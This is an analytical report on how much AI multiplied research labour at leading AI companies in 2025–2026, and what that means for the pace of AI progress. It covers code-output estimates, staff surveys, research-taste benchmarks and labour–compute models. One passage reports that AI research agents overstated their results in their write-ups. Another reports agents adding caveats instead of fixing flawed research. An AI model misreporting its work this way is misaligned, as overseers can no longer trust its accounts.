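The uplift hardly depends on how well extra code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If it substitutes poorly, researchers move their time away from coding, so coding must have become enormously faster to produce eight times as much code, which frees a lot of time for other work. If it substitutes well, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise in output. The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, close to the eightfold rise.

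The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa chose because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If researchers spent 70% of their time coding before AI, the same formula gives an uplift of 4.3. If they spent a third, it gives exactly 2, so Kwa's conclusion also fails if they spent less than that. Merged code is also an imperfect measure of research, because it leaves out many of the scripts that researchers write for a single experiment.

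AI may also write longer code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes a middle value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. He also thinks AI probably speeds up routine code more than difficult code, and correcting for both effects lowers the uplift from 2.83 to between 1.84 and 2.08. Without these corrections, the uplift would rise to 3.2 if AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

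The table uses the Cobb–Douglas formula to estimate the uplift in each of the three quarters for which Kwa gives a figure for merged code. The first estimate for each quarter takes the code at face value, and the second allows for longer code.

| Quarter | Merged code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Uplift at face value | Uplift if AI's code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.6 | 1.2 |
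| January to March 2026 | 5.8-fold | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| April to June 2026 | 8-fold | 2.8 | 2.1 |

In both columns, the uplift rises by about 80% in half a year. Longer code lowers the uplift but not its growth rate, unless AI's code became even longer during those months. The values for late 2025 also fit the results of METR's second trial, so most of the apparent conflict between the trial and Kwa's estimate may come from their different dates.

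These figures describe how much AI multiplies researchers' work, which can be more than it speeds up AI progress, because progress also depends on compute. Kwa notes that Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had sped up its progress by well under a factor of 2. That is compatible with an uplift above 2 for researchers, and so is METR's later estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic.

### What researchers say about their own output

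In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the answers should exclude most low-value extra work. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

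The developers in METR's first trial believed they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed, but the true figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimate of 4 would fall to 2.8. This matches Kwa's 2.83 only by coincidence, because nobody knows how much experienced users of agents misjudge their own speed. But even a fairly large error would leave an uplift of 2 or more. According to Kwa, a METR survey of engineers and researchers also found a self-reported uplift of around 2.

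In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited an earlier survey of its staff as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey had too few participants, poor framing and answer options that were too coarse, and pointed to its own finding that people are badly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. The March poll addressed some of these objections by having 130 participants give a number. It still relies on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI, and by 2026 few of them had recently worked without it.

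A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to asking how much AI speeds up current work or what fraction of the work AI does, because AI changes which work a company takes on. The commenter suggests asking about serial and parallel acceleration instead. A serial uplift of 2 means that everyone works twice as fast, and a parallel uplift of 2 is like having twice as many people. Serial uplift helps more, because extra researchers get in each other's way.

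According to usage data published by OpenAI, in mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of model output a day at the prices customers pay, and the organisation's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Output did not necessarily quadruple, because an hour of agent work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of human work. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more compute by then, which would have raised the number even without agents.

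The evidence suggests that the labour uplift at Anthropic was between 2 and 3 in mid-2026. The lower end assumes that much of the additional code is unnecessary, and the upper end assumes that AI also helps outside coding. For the uplift to be well below 2, staff would have to be overestimating their own output by more than a factor of two, and most of the additional code would have to be worth little.

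### Tests of research judgement

As AI speeds up coding, how much it increases researchers' output depends more on whether it can also decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Researchers often call this skill "research taste". Three groups tested parts of it in the second half of 2026.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The models and experts only described experiments, and a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill would not affect the result. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two experts tried each task, and the best expert attempt set the standard for that task.

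The main measure compares how much chip time a model and the best human expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. This multiplier applies to experiment compute, so it cannot simply replace the multiplier of 2 to 3 for labour.

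The multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The trends probably differ because scores rise slowly towards the end of an attempt, so a slightly better model can save many hours. The trend in the multiplier matters more to a company that is short of chips for experiments, and the trend in final scores matters more to one that wants results its staff could not get at all.

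Jaffe and Sherburn also found no component that was new to the literature in the models' 540 final submissions, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% changed the structure of one. The tasks evidently do not require invention, so they cannot show whether models are worse at it than people.

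*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which AI agents had to find a training technique that improved a model as much as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. The agents could spend thousands of dollars on chip time. The longer report of the same title (Owen, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and that the agents' write-ups overstated their results. The test may have been unusually hard or easy, since it used only one human method for comparison.

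In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. It did all the engineering itself, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors graded these papers and rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes. The original authors knew they were grading an AI and may have preferred their own approach, but automated reviewers also rejected most of the drafts.

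The agents began with ideas similar to the authors' but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether those ideas would work. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after 5. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

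### Why the results differ

| | Jaffe and Sherburn | Owen and Bye | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise a score on a set task | Find a new training method | Answer an open research question |
| Human standard | Best attempt in 40 hours of chip time | A recently published method | Work worth publishing at a leading conference |
| Best AI result | 2.3 times as efficient as the expert | 15% of the human gain | Two rejected papers |

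The human standard rises from left to right. An expert with 40 hours on one chip is unlikely to match the work of a team with months, so a model can beat the expert and still be far behind the team.

The tests also differ in how quickly an agent learns that it has made a mistake. In *TasteVal*, the best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied similarly gave up good ideas after a single small test. Such a misjudgement wastes a few hours of chip time when each submission gets a score, but it can send the whole project in the wrong direction when the agent is working on an open question.

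Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. If Opus 5.5's multiplier fell by the same proportion, it would go from 2.3 to about 1.1. That is roughly level with the best experts, although they could still see their scores.

Agents that can't do research alone can still provide a large labour uplift. Suppose a project takes a researcher 30 days of engineering and 10 days of deciding what to do and interpreting the results. If agents do all the engineering, the researcher needs only 10 days and the uplift is 40/10 = 4, even though the agents would have produced a bad paper without the researcher. If supervising the agents takes another five days, the uplift falls to 40/15, or about 2.7. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least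 once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

How much further AI can raise the uplift depends on how much of AI development resembles each test. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, fixing what breaks and trying again. Claude does well at such work when someone else sets the goal. In one project, it had to test how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while Claude's agents closed 97% with about $18,000 of compute. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so a high score on a small experiment may not carry over to the models a company sells. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work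 at leading companies is open-ended.

AI has also begun to help with the decisions that people still make. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor decision and asked its models what to do next. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good decision, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Following the model every time would therefore have made many good decisions worse, so researchers still have to judge when to take its advice.

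## From research labour to better models

When a company's researchers get 2.5 times as much done, its models improve less than 2.5 times as fast. The researchers still share the same chips for experiments, and part of the progress comes from larger training runs that would have happened anyway. Improvements also get harder to find, so the remaining speed-up wears off unless the help from AI keeps growing.

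### Researchers and their chips

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

speed of software research = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour and experiment compute both start at 1. Their exponents add up to 1, so a company that doubles both does research twice as fast. If only labour rises tenfold, research goes 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times as fast. Kwa used the same Cobb–Douglas form for code and other work.

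Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse. A tenfold uplift in labour would then speed up research 5.0-fold in the first case and 2.0-fold in the second. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives some evidence for the higher labour exponent. It reports that AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.22 for compute, since 0.1^0.22 = 0.6, and leaves 0.78 for labour. But probably few of these researchers have worked with a tenth of their chips, so they may have underestimated the slowdown.

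Using Greenblatt's main exponents, Kwa calculates that a labour uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and that doubling research speed requires an uplift of 3.52. Kwa also estimates that compute is tripling every year, which alone makes research about 1.6 times as fast after a year. In this formula, a year of compute growth speeds up research about as much as a labour uplift of 2.5.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats experiment compute as the only input to research, so labour uplift adds nothing. It adopts this assumption mainly because it is plausible and simplifies the calculation, so the paper is weak evidence that labour has no effect.

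### Can researchers replace experiments?

In the Cobb–Douglas form, 1% more labour always adds the same percentage to the speed of research, however few chips each researcher has. A more general formula drops this assumption:

speed of research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute. Economists call this formula the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Researchers can save compute by choosing experiments more carefully, running them on smaller models or stopping them early. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and beyond some point extra researchers can do little without more compute. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, with both exponents at 0.5.

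The table shows how much faster research goes when labour rises and compute stays the same.

| σ | ρ | Labour × 2.5 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | −∞ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
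| 2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

A tenfold uplift makes research 4.3 times as fast if σ is 2, but only 1.8 times as fast if σ is 0.5. At an uplift of 2.5, in the middle of the range for Anthropic in mid-2026, research is 1.7 times as fast with the higher σ and 1.4 times as fast with the lower. So unless σ is close to zero, its value has made only a modest difference so far. It would make an enormous difference after full automation, when research labour could rise a thousandfold.

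The formula is symmetric in the two inputs, so if σ is 0.5, unlimited chips could also at most double the present staff's research speed.

Epoch AI has argued that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is low, by analogy with American manufacturing, where economists estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, with an elasticity of 0.7, research on the same chips could become at most about six times as fast. Other estimates from the wider economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times.

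Forethought considers a limit below 10 implausible and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, which is weak evidence about a thousandfold change. They also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI may supply faster and cleverer ones. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model first, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent.

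Forethought also cites a survey that asked five AI researchers what would happen if research labour rose 900-fold. Their average answer implies that software would improve about ten times as fast. The CES formula gives the same result at ρ = −0.2. But the researchers' answers for overall progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold, and none of the five had seen a comparable increase in labour.

Forethought also argues that research needs experiments, and that compute is only a means of running them. If better methods halve the compute that an experiment needs, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. This helps less if the useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. As companies use better methods to train more capable models, these experiments still need as much compute as before.

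### Four companies and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for AI companies. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research it wants to do. Under this assumption, σ is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

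| What research needs besides staff | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | Strong substitutes |
| Experiments close in size to the largest training run | −0.10 | 0.18 | Nearly perfect complements |

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The same history can produce both answers. If wages stay level while the price of compute halves, and a company responds by giving each researcher six times as much compute, then σ = log 6 / log 2 = 2.58. But suppose the company's training runs also became six times as large. An experiment of that size needs six times the compute at half the price, so it costs three times as much as before. The price of an experiment has tripled, but each researcher can still run the same number, so σ is zero.

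The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with training runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that they don't always have to, because OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. A researcher who tested it only on small models could have missed most of its value.

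Forethought adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer experiments close to the size of those runs than it could ten years ago. If research depended on such experiments, software progress should have slowed. This is a good argument against σ being zero, but a milder shortage could have slowed progress somewhat without anyone noticing, because companies were also hiring many more researchers.

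Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle the question. They had no figures for each company's experiment compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every year, the ratio in a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so the estimate of −0.10 depends only on headcount, wages and the price and amount of training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, although the two sources may define training differently.

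The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe 0.89 as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, which would make labour and compute weak complements. It is also about one standard error from 1, so it is consistent with the Cobb–Douglas form. Better methods have made experiments of a given quality cheaper. An estimate that ignores this understates how far their price has fallen, and so overstates how readily companies substitute compute for labour. An elasticity near 1 is therefore a reasonable working assumption, though the evidence for it is thin.

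Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest ways to improve on them. A company could randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets. This would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The company could also ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

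The managers' answers would have to be very precise to distinguish between values of σ. In the CES formula, doubling only the number of researchers makes research 33% faster if σ is 0.5, 41% faster if it is 1 and 47% faster if it is 2.58. Questions about tenfold changes would distinguish these values better, but managers know less about changes that large.

### Why a constant uplift wears off

To include diminishing returns, Forethought's model of software progress uses the same growth equation as Ord, with labour and compute combined in the Cobb–Douglas form:

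growth rate of software = a × (labour^α × compute^(1−α))^λ × software^(−β)

Its middle estimates are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, and a is a constant. Trammell shows why λ is below 1 by comparing research with ordinary production (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). Twice as many factories can make twice as many goods, but a second copy of the same research paper is nearly worthless. With λ at 0.6, doubling all research inputs makes progress only 1.5 times as fast.

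With β at 0.25, the same research effort produces a growth rate 16% lower each time software doubles, because 2^(−0.25) = 0.84.

Suppose, for example, that a company has a constant uplift and its staff write one research paper a month. Each paper improves software a little, and successive doublings of software take 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.75 papers.

| Doubling | Papers needed | Months without AI | Months with an uplift of 2.5 |
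|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Second | 3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Third | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Fourth | 6.75 | 6.75 | 2.7 |

AI makes every doubling of software 2.5 times as fast, but each one still takes 50% longer than the one before, so the fourth takes longer than the first would have taken without AI. The example's first three paper counts come from Forethought, which uses them to show that progress speeds up under full automation. In that case, each doubling of software also doubles the number of AI researchers that fit on the same chips, so the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months.

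Real companies also hire people and buy chips, which can keep progress steady without any help from AI. Suppose that they would have doubled software every three months that way, the recent pace that Forethought assumes. (It counts gains in capability as well as efficiency, so its measure of software grows faster than software efficiency alone.) The labour uplift then jumps from 1 to 2.5 and stays there. Forethought's equation and middle estimates give the following pace of software progress, relative to the pace without AI:

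| Time since the uplift | If AI is like having 2.5 times as many staff | If AI makes everyone work 2.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| 1 year | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 2 years | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| 3 years | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Eventual lead over the path without AI | 5 months | 8 months |

The right-hand column starts higher because it shows a serial uplift instead of a parallel one. Forethought makes the same distinction for full automation, where 30 times as many researchers would speed up software progress 2.8-fold, but researchers who think 30 times as fast would speed it up 5.5-fold.

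In both columns, the extra speed disappears because the company reaches the harder problems sooner. With extra staff, for example, once software is three times as good as it would have been without AI, each further 1% improvement is 3^0.25 = 1.32 times as hard to find. This cancels the initial speed-up of 1.32, so the company keeps its lead but no longer extends it.

To sustain a faster pace of progress, a lab needs an uplift that keeps growing. If the uplift doubled every year, the pace would settle at 1.3 times the old one if the uplift works like extra staff, or 1.5 times if it works like faster work. Kwa's figures for merged code suggest that the uplift at Anthropic rose by about 80% in the first half of 2026, well above that rate.

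*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. AI gets more research done per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper treats tasks as complements, so greater efficiency alone runs into a limit like the one in Amdahl's law, and AI's uplift to research can keep rising for long only if AI continues to take over new kinds of work.

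### How uncertain the diminishing returns are

Forethought summarises the returns to research in a number called r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. In the equation above, r = αλ/β = 1.2. Forethought got this value by adjusting an estimate that Epoch AI made for computer vision.

| Forethought's reasoning | r |
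|---|---|
| Gains in training efficiency for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger scales of hardware with easy gains | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments matter more than the data, since they nearly triple the original estimate and then cut it by 70%. Forethought gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It also reports a similarly wide range for other kinds of software, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

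Two of the cuts to r apply to a company that gets no new chips. Before full automation, companies have been getting many, so a higher r may suit that period. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that the underlying estimates come from years in which compute and research grew together. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on the new chips. Raising r because chips are still arriving could then count the same gains twice, once as better research and once as more compute.

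The value of r matters most after full automation, when a value above 1 means progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts r for software at around 1 and the chance of such an acceleration at about 50%. Under partial automation, r mostly determines how far ahead a given uplift eventually takes a company. If the uplift of 2.5 were like extra staff, software would end up 1.4 times as good as without AI at r = 0.4, and 27 times as good at r = 3.6.

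### From faster engineering to faster progress

Greenblatt estimates in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that at the start of April 2026, AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic work 1.6 times as fast, but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The post explains why the second speedup is smaller, but doesn't give a number for each step between the two. Readers can fill in those numbers from Greenblatt's article on Mythos, published shortly afterwards.

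| Step | Speed with AI | Why the gain shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 1.6 | – |
| All research labour | 1.44 | AI helps less with other work, such as choosing ideas |
| Software research | 1.22 | Experiment compute does not rise with labour |
| Overall AI progress | 1.15 | Larger training runs also contribute, and AI does not speed them up |

For the second row, the article guesses that AI speeds up all labour 1.55-fold and engineering 1.75-fold, so labour as a whole gets 0.55/0.75 = 73% of the gain. Applied to the earlier 1.6, this gives 1 + 0.73 × 0.6 = 1.44. The third row is 1.44^0.55 = 1.22. For the last row, Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software:

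progress multiplier = 2/3 × 1.22 + 1/3 = 1.15

Experiment compute causes the largest loss, halving the gain from 44% to 22%. Software's share of progress matters less. The growth rates for training compute and software efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply a share between 44% and 62%, which would put the multiplier between 1.10 and 1.14.

The evidence suggests a labour uplift of 2 to 3 for Anthropic in mid-2026, which is higher than Greenblatt's inputs. The next table applies the same last two steps to higher uplifts, using each labour exponent that Greenblatt considers plausible.

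| Labour uplift | Progress multiplier, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.55 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 2.70 | 3.67 |

For an uplift of 2 to 3, the multiplier is between 1.3 and 1.6 with the main exponent and between 1.15 and 1.8 across all three exponents. Uncertainty about the exponent therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about the uplift. The calculation leaves out diminishing returns, so each multiplier describes the pace just after AI reaches that uplift. The multiplier would fall over the following years if the uplift stayed the same.

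Anthropic expects a given uplift to speed up AI progress much less than Greenblatt's formula implies. In April 2026, it estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed from AI. Redwood Research takes this to mean an uplift of about 40, because Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 4. Greenblatt's formula requires only 5.3. It would give 40 if the labour exponent were 0.25, which is below the range Greenblatt considers plausible.

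The CES form gives the same result with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, close to the estimate for manufacturing. Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether it makes a similar assumption. If the elasticity were 0.6, research labour, however much it grew, could make software research at most 2.8 times as fast on the same chips, and overall progress at most 2.2 times as fast.

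## How the two loops feed each other and compete for the same chips

A labour uplift of 2 to 3 makes AI progress about 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast if experiment compute stays the same. But a company whose researchers get more done will usually want to give them more chips, and revenue can pay for those. Each loop therefore makes the other more valuable over a few years. The company has a limited number of chips over a few months, though, and both loops depend on them.

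### Faster researchers need more chips

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and extra chips are of little use without good ideas to test. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) concludes from this that a company has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion to the labour uplift.

Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, shows why. A labour uplift of 2.5 multiplies the research gained from one extra chip by 2.5^0.55 = 1.66. If chips cost the same as before, it is worth adding more until an extra chip adds only as much research as it did before the uplift, which happens when experiment compute has also grown 2.5-fold.

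| Change | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| Labour uplift of 2.5 | 1.66 |
| 2.5 times the experiment compute | 1.51 |
| Both | 2.50 |

Separately, the two changes would add 0.66 and 0.51 to the speed of research, or 1.17 in total. Together they add 1.5, so about a fifth of the gain comes from combining them.

Growing experiment compute in proportion to the uplift is probably too much, though. It is the best choice under any formula in which doubling labour and compute doubles the speed of research, but Forethought's middle estimate is that doubling both makes research only 1.5 times as fast. With that estimate, an uplift of 2.5 justifies only about 1.5 times as much experiment compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, says Tadepalli concedes that research compute probably also gets more expensive as a company uses more of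 it, because the extra has to be bought or taken from training and customers.

### Research makes models cheaper to run

Some research reduces the computation a model needs for each answer. If a new method had halved that computation in the first six months of 2026, Anthropic would have spent $1.2 billion on serving customers instead of $2.4 billion, and its gross margin would have risen from 85% to 93%. The saving would have paid for about 13% of its compute.

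Anthropic could also have halved its prices and kept the same margin, but revenue would then have grown only if customers had more than doubled their use. Or it could have kept the old price and served twice as many requests on the same chips. This last option was probably the most attractive in 2026, because demand for model output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to a May estimate reported in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

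Not all research makes models cheaper to run. A better training method may produce a model that costs just as much to run, and a larger model usually costs more. Some savings come from engineering that has little to do with training. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to chips from four makers, and Forlini reports that this keeps its costs down.

Customers can also help research directly, because a company can train on some of what they do with its models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts the compute used this way separately and gives it 2% of all compute in a hypothetical example. The two loops do not compete for those chips, at least.

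### Investors pay for research in advance

The leading AI companies plan data centres that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's compute growth.

Expectations about the research loop may be part of the reason. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance that automated research will multiply a company's future revenue by ten. Expected revenue is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times as large as it would be without that chance, and nearly half of it depends on research not yet done. Spending the investor's money on experiment compute also makes that research more likely to succeed. Doubts about automated research would have the opposite effect, and could reduce the supply of chips even while sales were growing.

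AI companies give investors dates for this research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's filing goes further and makes the research loop a condition of commercial success. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's sales growth slowed in the third quarter, after a strong release from OpenAI. This is some evidence that a company with weaker models soon loses business, but it does not show that a company needs to automate research to keep up.

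Companies selling shares have a reason to promise growth, so the filing is weak evidence that Anthropic will close the loop, but better evidence of how it intends to spend the money. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic otherwise tries to sound like a normal company in the filing, which would have been easier without this plan. According to the filing, Anthropic would limit the pace of its research only if the rest of the industry did too.

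### Chips that could do either job

A chip serving a customer cannot be used at the same time to test a research idea, train the next model or run an agent for a researcher. Anthropic can move most of its chips between these uses. *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Podcast Digest's summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, describes compute as interchangeable between building models, speeding up internal work and serving customers.

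The main exception is capacity that cloud companies use to sell the models on their own platforms. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that an AI company may be unable to redirect these chips to research. Such chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft's capacity for running OpenAI's models may have been up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

Research agents can therefore reduce a company's sales. In August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used $600 or more of model output each day. At that rate, use over 250 working days comes to at least $150,000. OpenAI gave up about that much revenue for each such researcher if customers were waiting for the capacity, but almost none if the chips would otherwise have been idle.

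### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide their compute

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well they oversee their agents. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

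In Anthropic's own snapshot of one week, July 13 to 20, 2026, safety research received 6% of the compute for AI research and development. Two accounts explain a second figure, 12%, differently. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum, describes it as safety's share of the compute for AI-led research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that goes to AI-led research. The first reading is more likely, because PyTorchKR lists both percentages under a measure of safety's share. If that reading is right, the 12% does not show how much compute Anthropic's research agents use.

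Neither percentage shows how Anthropic divides its chips between customers and research, but the other measures show that the company uses AI heavily in its own work. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, though it did none of that work fully autonomously, and about 30,000 agents were active at once on the most-used internal platform.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the split between customers and everything else.

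| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving customers | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| All other compute | $1.3 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Customers' share | 43% | 27% |

The calculation treats the whole cost of serving customers as compute. If some of that cost was customer support or payment fees, the true shares of compute used to serve customers are lower. If Anthropic counts the cost of serving free users elsewhere, they are higher. But the share probably did fall, since compute for other purposes grew fivefold while the cost of serving customers grew 2.4-fold. This also fits Epoch AI's finding that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training.

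Outsiders know OpenAI's total compute better than how the company divides it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of 384,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Anthropic had a little over 1 million at the end of 2025. These totals combine research, training and serving. By the 2024 estimate, final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research compute, leaving 90% for experiments and other development work.

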